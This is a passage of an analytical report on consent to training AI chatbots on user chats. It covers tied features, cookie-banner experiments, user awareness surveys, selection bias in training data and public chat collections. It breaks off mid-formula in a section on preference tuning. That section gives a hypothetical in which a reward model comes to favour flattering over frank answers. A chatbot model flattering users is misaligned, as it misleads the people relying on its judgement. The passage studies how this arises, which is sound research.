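The company's legal position is weaker if the chats include the nurse's diagnosis. Canadian regulators generally expect express consent for sensitive information, and China's law requires separate consent for it. The company could not easily get either kind of consent from one switch that also controls her saved letters.

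## Do people who accept training understand and want it?

Many chatbot users do not know that companies train on their chats, and even more do not know that they can refuse. Leaving the training setting on is therefore weak evidence of what they want. They might still agree if asked clearly. In a large experiment on website cookies, which involve a similar choice, most people accepted even when the design did not steer them. No developer appears to have published the share of its users who turn training off, and nobody seems to have published an experiment on how many people allow training only to keep a feature.

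### What a click would have to show

Suppose the nurse turns on a setting that saves her chats and also lets the company train on them. Her click would be a real choice about training if she knew the setting allowed it, would have agreed if asked about training alone, and could have refused without losing something she needs.

To understand what she is accepting, a user would have to know that her chats may help train later models, that a stranger may read them, and that she is free to refuse. She wouldn't need technical knowledge. Whether she wants it is harder to observe, because she makes the same click whether she is glad to help improve the chatbot or only wants her old letters back.

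A person can meet one of these conditions and fail another, and an acceptance rate counts all such people alike. The nurse might understand training, dislike it, and accept it for the sake of her letters. Her colleague would lose almost nothing by refusing but has never heard of the setting. A third user might be happy to share but have never been asked.

### A field experiment with cookie banners

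The most informative experiment concerns cookies, small files that let websites and advertisers recognise a person's browser. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had American adults who used Chrome install an extension that showed its own cookie banners. Where technically possible, the extension passed each choice on to the website, so the choices had real consequences. The 563 people in the final sample visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. Each time the extension had a banner to show on a new site, it picked one of six designs at random.

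The neutral design showed "accept all", "reject all" and a settings button on the same screen, in the same colour. On the assigned sites, participants who saw it accepted all cookies 65% of the time and rejected them all 24% of the time. In ordinary browsing, they accepted all cookies 61% of the time and rejected them all 14% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, they closed the banner without choosing.

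Hiding "reject all" behind the settings button cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites, or about three-quarters, and by 9.4 points in ordinary browsing. Acceptance rose by less, 8.3 and 5.4 points, because some people closed the banner or chose particular kinds of cookies instead. Hiding "accept all" had a larger effect, cutting acceptance by 46 points on the assigned sites and 43 in ordinary browsing. Many people seem to have a preference but won't make an extra click to act on it.

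Colour and order mattered much less. Putting "accept all" at the top raised acceptance by at most 3.8 points, and greying out the other buttons as well made no detectable difference. If chatbot users behave similarly, regulators reviewing a training prompt should worry more about how many steps it takes to refuse than about the colour of the buttons.

Many participants also misunderstood what happened when they closed a cookie banner without making a choice. American websites normally treat this as acceptance, but in the final survey 52.2% thought it meant refusing cookies, 21.7% thought it meant accepting them, and the rest were unsure. After allowing for these beliefs, the researchers estimate that about 30% of people meant to refuse, roughly twice the share who clicked "reject all" on the neutral banner in ordinary browsing.

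The three most common reasons people gave for accepting were trust in the website (38.6%), convenience (21.9%), and wanting the site to work properly (17.6%), which are sensible reasons but don't include wanting to be tracked.

On the neutral banner, only about 3% of choices on the assigned sites were for particular kinds of cookies. Across all the designs, 83% of the people who chose selectively accepted cookies for preferences and functions, while only 7% accepted cookies for selecting and reporting on advertisements. This group is too small and unusual to represent everyone, but its choices are what one would expect if many people accept a bundle because they want only part of it.

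### When accepting by default serves people better

Farronato and colleagues also estimated how well different policies would serve users, measured by consumer surplus. Here that means the value people get from their cookie settings minus the time and trouble of choosing, in dollars. Only the differences between policies are meaningful. The right-hand column covers the users whom the model classes as strongly disliking tracking, about 18% of the total.

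| Policy | Average user, $ per week | Users who strongly dislike tracking, $ per week |
|---|---|---|
| Banner hides "reject all"; closing it means accepting | 2.03 | −2.63 |
| Clear banner; closing it means rejecting | 2.58 | 0.91 |
| Clear banner; closing it means accepting | 2.65 | −0.12 |
| No banners; every site gets acceptance | 5.81 | 0.37 |
| No banners; every site gets rejection | 4.98 | 5.03 |
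| One personal choice that covers every site | 6.63 | 5.03 |

Accepting everywhere without asking therefore serves the average user better than asking on every site, even with a clear banner. Rejecting everywhere also serves the average user better than any kind of banner, so the gain comes mainly from not having to answer. Participants spent 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner in ordinary browsing and visited about 53 sites a week. If every site had a banner, the time they spent answering would be worth about $4 a week at the average American wage of $36 an hour.

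A chatbot's training setting is one decision for a whole account, so asking about it takes each user a few seconds in total. A default therefore saves almost no time, and the relevant comparison is between the two clear banners. In that comparison, the accept default is ahead by 7 cents a week on average, but people who strongly dislike tracking lose about a dollar. That is weak support for turning training on by default. The policy that did best was one personal choice that applies everywhere, which is much like asking each chatbot user once.

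The estimates also leave out effects on third parties, such as the nurse's sister, whose divorce is mentioned in a chat. They treat people's choices as a guide to what is good for them, correcting only for visual tricks and mistakes about closing the banner. One passage describing the model swaps the 52% and the 22% who held opposite beliefs about closing. This may be only an error in the text, but if the calculation has the same swap, the figures for the banner policies would change.

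### Three older experiments

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested cookie banners on 40 people and found that removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed options on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The effect of removing the button was far larger than the 5 to 8 point increase in the newer experiment, but the 2020 estimate is less reliable because it comes from so few people.

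Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) studied harsher methods in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* by offering American adults a dubious identity-protection service. Of those who got a neutral offer, 11.3% accepted. Mild manipulation raised this to 25.8%, and aggressive manipulation raised it to 41.9%, for example by making people wait through several screens before they could decline. Only the aggressive version made people angry, which gives companies a reason to prefer mild pressure.

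Neither experiment offered people anything worth having in return for their data. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) did in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, a study of more than 3,000 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked the students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students free pizza in return. Those offered pizza were more likely to give genuine addresses, including those who said they cared about privacy. A tied feature also rewards people for sharing data, and saved history is worth more to a regular user than pizza. The students' concern for privacy may never have been strong, or a small immediate reward may outweigh a risk that is remote and, in this case, falls mostly on other people.

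### What chatbot users know about training

The best survey of awareness is Grosse and Ebert's (2025) *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, which screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in mid-2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of these regular users, 35.8% knew that companies could use their data to improve a model, 53.8% did not know, and 10.5% believed that companies did not do this. Far fewer, 14.1%, knew that they could opt out, and 76.5% were unsure whether they could.

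Awareness may not have changed much two years later. In a DuckDuckGo survey reported by CyberInsider in August 2026, 53% of respondents did not know that companies may train on conversations, or were unsure. DuckDuckGo argues on its page about the results, *Survey*, that people like AI companies' practices less the more they learn about them. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion because it sells itself on privacy. The survey's awareness figure is close to the British one, but the two surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't establish a trend.

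People who know about training in general may also not think of it while writing a letter. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a small study in which people completed tasks with a chatbot whose privacy settings, as in ChatGPT, were behind the profile icon. None of them looked for the training control. When the researchers added a panel that displayed it, eight of the ten participants explored the privacy controls. Ten people are too few for a reliable percentage, and those who explored the controls did not necessarily use them to refuse training. Still, without the panel, nobody made a decision about training, and a company's records would have shown them all as allowing it.

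Interviews show more clearly what people think they are agreeing to. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 ChatGPT users, and 14 had not heard of the training opt-out. Eight believed their messages were used only to judge the quality of the answers, so they struggled to see how their words could reappear in a reply to someone else. Ten understood that their words could be training data, but two of them thought the data would train a personal version that only they used. Someone who believes this may willingly allow training but be mistaken about what they have allowed.

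When the researchers explained to 16 of the interviewees that models can memorise personal details and repeat them, four became more worried. Most did not, often because they felt they had shared nothing sensitive. Many participants liked the idea of contributing data to improve the system. One wanted an opt-out to protect the model's training rather than himself, because he often typed nonsense to test ChatGPT and thought OpenAI should keep it out of the training data.

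A more recent study, *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), found confusion even among people who had seen a training control. It asked people how various controls would affect their willingness to discuss emotional matters with a chatbot. An opt-out from training did much worse than controls for deleting chats, and the most common complaint was that people did not understand how training worked. Opting out has no visible result, unlike deleting a chat, so people have to trust the company to comply.

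### When people believe in a tie that isn't there

The interviews also provide rare direct evidence on tied features. When Zhang and colleagues did their study in August 2023, ChatGPT's easy opt-out from training still switched off chat history. Four of the 19 participants did not want to opt out because they would lose their history, and a fifth hesitated. One of the four called the arrangement "like something mandatory". A separate opt-out form let users keep their history, but none of the 19 found it.

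These five people could not refuse training without giving up too much. Some of them knew about training before the interview, so being informed about it was not enough to make their consent free. The sample is too small to estimate how common such people are among ChatGPT's users.

*Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) examines about 2.5 million posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, written between December 2022 and July 2024. The researchers used a language model to pick out roughly 30,000 posts on security or privacy, then read several hundred of these themselves to find the main themes.

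Some people on the forum complained about a feature that really was tied to training. One paying subscriber was annoyed that the code interpreter, which lets ChatGPT run programs, worked only with chat history enabled, which at that time also meant allowing training. Others wondered whether they had lost voice chat or access to the iPhone app because they refused training, or whether OpenAI had broken the scrolling on purpose to punish them. Ali and colleagues found no difference in features between accounts with training on and off.

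Users who wrongly believe they will lose a feature if they refuse training can be as reluctant to refuse as users who really would lose it. OpenAI separated chat history from training in 2024, but a user who remembers the old arrangement, or has read an outdated guide to it, may leave training on to keep a history they would no longer lose. OpenAI also renamed the setting, and people on the forum complained that the guides still described the old one. A company that separates a feature from training therefore has to say so next to the switch, or some of the old pressure to accept will remain.

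### What people would trade for a better chatbot

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users what data they would give a chatbot in return for more personalised answers. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), with 50 as neutral. Willingness to give access averaged 62.9 for chat history, 34.9 for search history, 21.4 for their device and 16.6 for email. When the offer was instead a premium subscription worth $200 a month, willingness hardly changed for chat history and rose only to 24.7 for email.

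The average participant was moderately willing to trade past chats for a better service, although 82% considered such chats sensitive. This supports the view that some people accept these bargains knowingly. It also suggests that the two main features Gemini ties to training, saved history and connected apps, put different amounts of pressure on people to accept it. Someone who would never connect an inbox to a chatbot loses nothing if refusing training rules out that connection.

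But the question was about giving a chatbot access to data for the participant's own benefit, and training mostly benefits other people. Another part of the survey was closer to training. Each participant judged 30 invented scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations. On average, participants rated the scenarios' appropriateness at 37.6 out of 100, on the disapproving side. They found training future AI models no less acceptable than improving the user experience or studying AI's risks to society.

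Whether participants were told mattered more than the purpose. Scenarios in which they were not informed scored about 4 points lower than those in which they were asked for consent in advance, but simply informing them scored almost the same as asking. A company could cite this to defend a well-publicised opt-out. But all the scenarios were hypothetical, the effects were small, and the British survey's findings hardly describe a well-publicised opt-out.

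### The missing opt-out rates

No developer appears to have published how many people have turned off training, though every developer that offers the setting can count them. The closest figure is the negligible number of Canadian opt-outs that OpenAI reported to regulators, but it covers a period when opting out also meant losing chat history. It therefore does not show what people do when they can refuse training and keep the feature.

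Surveys are weak evidence of how many chatbot users opt out of training. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, 14% of the participants who were shown the training opt-out said they had used it in earlier emotional conversations. This figure relies on people's memories and covers only emotional conversations, so it can't be treated as the opt-out rate for chatbot users in general.

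Even an official opt-out rate would be hard to interpret without knowing what share of users had ever seen the setting. If 5% of all users opt out and only 10% have seen the setting, then half of those who saw it refused. If everyone has seen it, the same rate means that 95% were content to leave training on, or at least not bothered enough to change it.

### Two explanations for high acceptance

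Companies can argue that people accept training because they value the product and don't much mind. Their best evidence is the cookie experiment, in which over 60% of people accepted tracking even though a reject button was clearly visible. Some of the ChatGPT users interviewed were willing to contribute their data, and so were some Reddit users, one of whom wrote, "I'd give them all my data to improve the bot if I could!" People's behaviour also fits this argument, since 47% of respondents in the survey by Tran and colleagues used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice despite their doubts about its privacy.

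People may instead accept because companies steer them into it, or because they have given up. Ali and colleagues describe a group of resigned users who see no point in resisting because they believe someone will collect their data anyway. Resigned users may accept even a neutral request, so removing the steering would not be enough to show what they want.

This objection also applies to the cookie results. Jin (2026), an economist who discussed the experiment at an FTC event, asked whether 61–65% was surprisingly high given how much concern people express about privacy in surveys, and whether people accepted because they feared websites would work less well if they refused. That loss is only a vague possibility with a cookie banner, but it is certain when a chatbot feature is tied to training, and the company usually announces it.

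Research on cookies also doesn't give a single natural acceptance rate that can be applied to chats. Farronato and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which 77% to 83% of people accepted cookies without being nudged. They also cite a 2024 acceptance rate of about 44% for Apple's request to let apps track people, but the wording of that request discourages sharing. Chats are often more personal than browsing records, which should lower acceptance. But participants were about 7 points more likely to accept cookies on sites they regularly visited, and many people use their chatbot every day.

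When training is on by default, most users do not seem to have made a decision, so neither willingness nor resignation quite describes them. Among people who knowingly accept training, the evidence suggests that a sizeable group shares willingly and another group agrees only to keep something they value. The view that people accept training out of resignation is probably too pessimistic about the first group. But the size of the second group is unknown, and it matters most for judging consent tied to product features.

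### An experiment that would separate them

A company could find that number by randomly assigning new users to two versions of a chatbot that can save their history. In the tied version, users would answer one question covering both saving chats and training on them. In the separate version, they would answer a question about each. Both versions would describe training in the same words, have equally prominent buttons, and start with nothing selected.

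If 80% of people allowed training in the tied version and 55% in the separate one, the tie would account for 25 percentage points. About 31% of the permissions in the tied group (25 out of 80), including the nurse's, would then disappear without the tie. If the two rates were nearly equal, critics would have to accept that the tie had little effect and that most people who wanted the feature were content to share. The calculation assumes that nobody who would allow training on its own refuses the bundle out of irritation. If some people do, the tie produces more of the permissions than the 25-point difference suggests.

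The 55% who agreed in the separate group could still include people who did not understand the question or saw no point in refusing. The company could check for the first kind by showing a random half of each group a short explanation, including that contractors may read chats, and seeing whether fewer of them agree. It could check for the second by asking everyone afterwards whether they believed refusing would make any difference. It could also let people reverse their choice with one click a month later, when they have a better idea of what they tell the chatbot.

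A large developer could easily run the experiment, since detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 55% takes about 1,500 people per group by the usual statistical standards. Outside researchers could also run it by building their own chatbot interface on a commercial model, as long as they actually trained something on the chats of those who agreed. They would find it harder to recreate the pressure on the nurse, which comes from months of saved letters, because a volunteer who has used a chatbot for a week has little history to lose.

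Companies could avoid this problem by using data from existing products. OpenAI could compare how many long-standing users allowed training before and after April 2024, when it stopped tying chat history to training, although the setting's new name and the publicity about the change would make the result harder to interpret. Google's change to Gemini could be more useful because the company planned to introduce the separate switch gradually. If Google chose at random who got the switch first, and did not change anyone's default at the same time, it may already have the data to compare established users who had the switch with those who did not.

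## Whose conversations end up in the training data?

Most of the conversations come from people who use personal accounts and have never changed the training setting. If a company requires users to allow training in order to get a feature, people who want that feature are also overrepresented in the data. No developer appears to have published how the people in its training data differ from those left out. The available evidence comes from statistical theory, an experiment with Facebook users, medical research and a few public collections of chats.

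### The error in a self-selected sample

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its users ask about their health, but can look only at users who allow training. If those users are unusual, the company's answer will be wrong. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the size of this error:

average among sharers − average among all users = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

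- **ρ** (rho) is the correlation between sharing and the trait. It is zero if people with the trait are exactly as likely to share as everyone else, and negative if they are less likely to.
- **f** is the proportion of users in the data. The term √((1 − f)/f) equals 3 when 10% of users share, 1 when half do, and a third when 90% do. It falls to zero when everyone shares.
- **σ** (sigma) is the trait's standard deviation, which measures how much users differ. For a yes-or-no trait that a proportion p of users have, it is √(p(1 − p)). If all users were alike, σ would be zero and a single user would be enough.

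To derive the formula, let R be 1 for users who share and 0 for the rest. The error equals the covariance between R and the trait, divided by f. That covariance is ρ times the trait's standard deviation, σ, times R's standard deviation, √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula.

This is only algebra, so it holds whatever people's reasons for sharing, but it assumes the data are accurate. If the nurse leaves out her diagnosis because she knows the company trains on chats, that adds another error, which the formula does not cover.

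*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that random sampling works because it keeps ρ tiny, at roughly one divided by the square root of the population. For a chatbot with 900 million users, that is about 0.00003, but nothing keeps ρ that small when people choose whether to be included.

Even a slightly larger correlation makes a large sample much less accurate. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large 2016 election survey and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would estimate his support no better than a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) found a similar problem in 2024. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were about as informative as 19 randomly chosen people, although the pollster had matched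 its sample to American adults on traits such as gender and race.

Meng stresses that a dataset can be very good for one purpose and useless for another. A company's chats might accurately reflect which languages its users write in but badly understate how often they discuss their health. Training a model also differs from estimating an average, so the formula describes the skew in the data but not its effect on the model.

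### A thousand users, with and without a tied feature

A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000 users, 300 of whom are privacy-sensitive. Under an opt-in, 5% of the privacy-sensitive users (15 people) and 20% of the others (140 people) allow training. Privacy-sensitive users are then 9.7% of the people in the data, compared with 30% of all users. Under an opt-out, 60% of the privacy-sensitive users (180 people) and 90% of the others (630 people) leave training on, and the privacy-sensitive share of the data rises to 22.2%.

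Meng's formula shows why the opt-out does better:

- Opt-in: −0.19 × 2.33 × 0.458 = −0.203, an error of about 20 percentage points.
- Opt-out: −0.35 × 0.48 × 0.458 = −0.078, an error of about 8 points.

The correlation is stronger under the opt-out, but the error is smaller because the data cover so many more people. Both datasets are still much less informative than they look. For estimating the share of privacy-sensitive users, the 155 people in the opt-in data are as informative as a random sample of about 5 users, and the 810 in the opt-out data are as informative as a random sample of about 35. Those equivalent sample sizes would hardly change if the company had 100 million users who behaved the same way.

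Now suppose the company saves chat history only for users who allow training, and half of each group wants saved history. Among users who want it, 60% of the privacy-sensitive group and 80% of the others allow training under the opt-in. Under the opt-out, 90% and 98% do. Users who don't want saved history behave as before.

| Arrangement | People in the data | Privacy-sensitive | Want saved history |
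|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 30% | 50% |
| Opt-in | 155 | 9.7% | 50% |
| Opt-in, history tied to training | About 448 | 22% | 83% |
| Opt-out | 810 | 22.2% | 50% |
| Opt-out, history tied to training | 883 | 25.5% | 54% |

Tying saved history to training consent brings in privacy-sensitive people who would otherwise have refused, but it also makes people who want saved history overrepresented in the data. A company that checked only whether privacy-sensitive people were missing would conclude that the tie had made its data more representative.

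The new skew is large under the opt-in and small under the opt-out, because tying consent to features can only change the minds of people who would otherwise refuse. In the opt-out example, there are only 190 such people. Gemini's Keep Activity setting was on by default, so the last row is the closer match. How close it is depends on how many Gemini users would have refused if they had lost nothing by refusing, and that number is unknown.

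Counting people also understates the skew, because companies train on conversations and heavy users write more of them. If people who want saved history write four times as many chats as the others, they account for 80% of all chats, but would account for 95% of those in the training data under the tied opt-in.

### A feature is worth more to some people than others

A tied feature selects people differently from a cash payment. Lin (2020), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, describes two reasons for refusing to share data. One is a taste for privacy, which Lin calls intrinsic. The other is instrumental, meaning the loss a person expects if the company learns the information. In Lin's model, people share if the compensation is greater than the sum of the two:

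compensation > taste for privacy + expected loss

The nurse may dislike the thought of a stranger reading her chats. She may also fear that her employer will find out about her diagnosis. Her colleague may value privacy just as much but have no diagnosis to worry about.

A company can't assume that the people who refuse to share their chats are the ones with the most sensitive chats. Refusing would suggest that they had something to hide if people cared only about what they expected to lose by sharing, but some people also value privacy for its own sake. Lin compared the two motives in an experiment that recorded participants' personal information before asking whether they would share it with a company, so the data covered both people who shared and people who refused. Participants valued privacy for its own sake at anywhere from nothing to about $5 for each item of demographic data, and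 these differences did more than expected losses to determine who shared.

In Lin's model, everyone receives the same compensation, but saved history is worth far more to the nurse than to her colleague. When a company offers a feature in exchange for consent to training, the data it collects therefore also depend on how much each person values that feature. Saved history would bring in more data from people with long-running projects, while email search would bring in more from people who are comfortable connecting an inbox to a chatbot. Those groups probably ask for different things, although nobody seems to have measured this.

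### Who responds to defaults and prices

The design of the request also affects who agrees. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 American Facebook users for the lowest price they would accept to share their data, including posts, likes and friends, with the researchers and with advertisers. Each participant had a 2% chance of actually exchanging data for money, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

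The researchers randomly varied the default answer and the list of prices. Either "yes" was already selected (opt-out), "no" was already selected (opt-in), or participants had to choose. The prices ran either from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100. Participants valued their data 22% less under the opt-out default than under the opt-in default, and 37% less with the lower price list than with the higher one. In about 18% of the answers, participants refused at any price.

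Younger, poorer and less educated participants valued their data less, as did people who often clicked on Facebook advertisements. The same groups responded most strongly to the design. A company that chooses whichever design collects the most data can therefore collect even more from people who were already overrepresented.

This pattern came mainly from the price list. How much people valued their data had a correlation of −0.46 with how strongly the price list affected them, but only −0.04 with how strongly the default did. Switching from opt-in to opt-out therefore had a proportionally similar effect on people however much they valued their data. Chatbot companies rely on defaults and rarely show prices, so the problem may be smaller for them than the headline result suggests.

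In a 2023 draft, Lin and Strulov-Shlain estimated how much data a company would lose by choosing the least biased design over the one that collected the most data. They measured bias as the average gap between participants who shared data and all participants in traits such as age, income and education. At the same price for data, the least biased design reduced this gap by 46.5% on average and collected 7.7% less data.

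These figures depend on the method. The 2023 draft also estimated that reducing bias by 10% would reduce the amount of data by 1.7% at the median price, or 8.5% if averaged across prices. In the 2024 version, Lin and Strulov-Shlain calculate that a company should switch designs if it values a 10% reduction in bias more than a 0.36% increase in data. The abstract published in *Marketing Science* repeats the findings on the default and the price list but gives no figure for the trade-off. All the versions conclude that collecting as much data as possible can make the data less representative.

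Collecting more data can also help. Once most of the people who share easily are in the data, newcomers must come from the underrepresented groups. The 2023 draft found that the two designs became more alike as the proportion of people sharing approached 100%. This supports the opt-out on statistical grounds. If nearly everyone leaves training on, a company can gain little demographic balance by redesigning the request, whereas it could gain much more under an opt-in, where few people share.

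Lin and Strulov-Shlain present the experiment as showing how design can skew data, and they warn that the effects may be larger or smaller in other settings. Selling a list of friends to advertisers for cash is very different from letting a company train on chats in return for saved history.

### People who refuse to share medical records

Medical research offers some of the best evidence on how people who consent differ from people who refuse, because hospitals hold records on both. *Written Informed Consent and Selection Bias in Observational Studies Using Medical Records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies with 161,604 eligible patients, 66.9% of whom allowed researchers to use their records. Patients who agreed differed from those who did not in characteristics such as age, sex, education, income and health, but the size and direction of these differences varied.

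*Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health Data in Scientific Research* (De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) compares consent rates across 15 studies. The average rate was 84% under opt-in procedures, and the rate was 96.8% in the one study that used only an opt-out. Another study tried both, and got 21% with the opt-in and 95.6% with the opt-out. The opt-in also produced more bias, with men and people with more education and higher incomes more likely to consent. Only two of the studies used an opt-out, so the comparison is less secure than one would expect from 15 studies.

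Richer and better educated people were more willing to share medical records for research. Lin and Strulov-Shlain found almost the reverse for Facebook data, which these groups were less willing to sell. The reward may explain part of the difference, since $50 matters more to someone with little money, while helping research may appeal more to people who know and trust it. A chatbot feature is a third kind of reward, so neither result shows which groups it would attract.

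The finding that opt-ins leave out more people and produce more skewed data probably applies to chatbots too, since it also follows from Meng's formula when few people share. Patients' consent rates probably don't apply, because patients are often answering a request from a hospital they trust and usually lose nothing by refusing. A patient who refuses also leaves behind a complete record, whereas a wary chatbot user can stop mentioning sensitive subjects.

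### Chats that are missing whatever the user's setting

AI companies generally exempt business accounts from training, so the training data underrepresent professional uses of chatbots, and the work they do include comes disproportionately from freelancers, students and employees using personal accounts. Google also exempts European developers on the free tier of its Gemini API, which excludes their data even if they would have agreed to share it.

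Other gaps depend on the topic. People who allow training can still move a sensitive conversation to a temporary chat. Suppose one chat in ten is about health and users move half of these to temporary chats. The company loses only 5% of all chats, but the share of the remaining chats that are about health falls from 10% to 5.3%. No user has opted out, so counting users by age or country would not reveal this gap. Filters that remove sensitive chats widen it. No developer seems to have published how often people use temporary chats or what they discuss in them.

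Feedback buttons add some chats to the training data from people who have refused training. These chats probably include an unusual number of very good and very bad answers, because people have most reason to rate those.

The most detailed public account of ChatGPT use, *How People Use ChatGPT*, has the same gaps. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked at OpenAI, analysed a large sample of messages from personal plans, excluding users who had opted out of training or said they were under 18. By mid-2025, more than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. About 4% concerned computer programming, and about 2% concerned relationships and personal reflection.

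Leaving these users out respected their choice, but the study therefore covers roughly the pool of chats available for training and can't show how that pool differs from ChatGPT use as a whole. The figure for relationships and personal reflection is probably the most prone to error, because people who discuss these subjects have more reason to opt out. If few people opt out, the error may still be small.

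### What public collections of chats contain

Researchers have published several large collections of real conversations, each with a different skew. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to tied consent. It offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models to anyone who agreed to let the researchers collect and publish their chats. Users had to accept the terms and then confirm that they agreed to publication. In just over a year, *WildChat* collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 IP addresses.

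About 30% of those addresses were in Russia, mainland China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. This is consistent with people sharing their conversations when they valued access more than privacy, since free access is most valuable to people who can't easily get it elsewhere. The location data alone can't prove that this was the reason.

WildChat also contains a lot of sexual and abusive material. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages, and sexual content made up nearly nine-tenths of the toxic messages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the service attracted such conversations because it did not require an account. It can be hard to guess which way a sample leans, even for people who know how it was collected. The researchers expected many users to come from the IT community, since the chatbot was on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and people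 had posted links to it on Reddit. This could have led to an excess of coding questions, but in a sample of English conversations, only 6.7% were about coding and 61.9% involved help with writing or creative writing.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a million conversations from a free website where people could try and compare 25 models. Users agreed by accepting the terms of use. Zheng and colleagues believe most users were hobbyists and researchers testing the latest models. In their sample of English conversations, coding and software were the most common subjects. Some groups of nearly identical prompts seemed to come from scripts.

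WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each contain about a million conversations from about 200,000 internet addresses, but chatbot use looks very different in the two collections. Some of the difference comes from how the researchers classified topics. But neither collection is representative just because it is large, which is Meng's point about large datasets.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a third method in *ShareChat*, collecting 142,808 conversations that people had already made public through the sharing links of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. These users chose which chats to publish after seeing how they had turned out. The conversations were longer than those in the other two collections, and the moderation tool flagged fewer of the users' messages than in WildChat.

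| Collection | How people agreed | User messages flagged by OpenAI's tool | Most common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Explicit consent in return for free access | 6.05% | Help with writing, including creative writing |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Terms of use on a free website | 3.08% | Coding and software |
| ShareChat | Publishing a link to a finished chat | 2.9% | Looking for information |

The method of consent is only one possible reason for these differences. The collections also cover different years, products and kinds of users. The figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a sample of 1,000 examples that Zhao and colleagues checked.

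A commercial chatbot's training data is probably less skewed than WildChat. Letting researchers publish a chat exposes a person more than letting a company train on it, so WildChat probably put off more privacy-sensitive people. Most companies that run commercial chatbots also know more about their users, which discourages some of the anonymous misuse.

Yan and colleagues argue that neither their collection nor WildChat gives a true picture of chatbot use, and that researchers should treat the two as complementary. A developer could get a much truer picture, because it knows each account's country, plan and number of chats, even for people who refuse training. It could use these records to calculate Meng's correlation for each of those traits without reading any conversations. Comparing topics would be harder, because the developer would have to analyse the chats of people who had asked it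 not to train on them.

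## How does a skewed sample of conversations change a model's behaviour?

A skewed sample changes a model's behaviour if the people in it want different answers from the people left out. Preference tuning can turn a modest imbalance in the recorded judgements into a large one in the model's answers. Experiments show that users' feedback changes how chatbots behave and that training on ratings from different groups produces different models. Nobody appears to have measured how much of either effect comes from who consents to training.

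### One reward model for many people

Suppose the nurse asks a chatbot whether her sick-leave letter is ready to send. It could tell her frankly that the letter is too long and reveals more about her diagnosis than her employer needs to know, or it could flatter her by calling the letter excellent. When people compare answers like these and choose one, their choices partly determine which kind later models give.

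The formula that predicted the choice between the nurse's warm and stiff drafts is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model assumes each answer has a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect imperfectly. Developers can also work backwards from the choices to the scores. If answer i wins a share P of its comparisons with answer j, the best-fitting gap between their scores, r(i) and r(j), is:

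r(i) − r(j) = ln(P / (1 − P))

The formula doesn't include who made each choice. If two groups disagree and the reward model can't use the conversation to tell them apart, it fits one set of scores to their pooled choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves more generally that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this to a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing different people's wishes. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that skips the reward model.

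In a hypothetical example, group A prefers the frank answer 80% of the time, and group B prefers the flattering one 70% of the time. If each group supplies half of the comparisons, the flattering answer wins 45% of them:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 70% = 45%

If group A supplies only a quarter, the flattering answer wins 57.5%:

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 70% = 57.5%

Flattery now has the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind. The turning point comes when group A supplies 40% of the comparisons.

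### How tuning enlarges a small lead

A chatbot that did nothing but chase high scores could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to like. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for departing from the original model, and tuning maximises:

average score − τ × departure from the original model

Here τ (tau) is the penalty weight. The departure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to:

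original probability × e^(score / τ)

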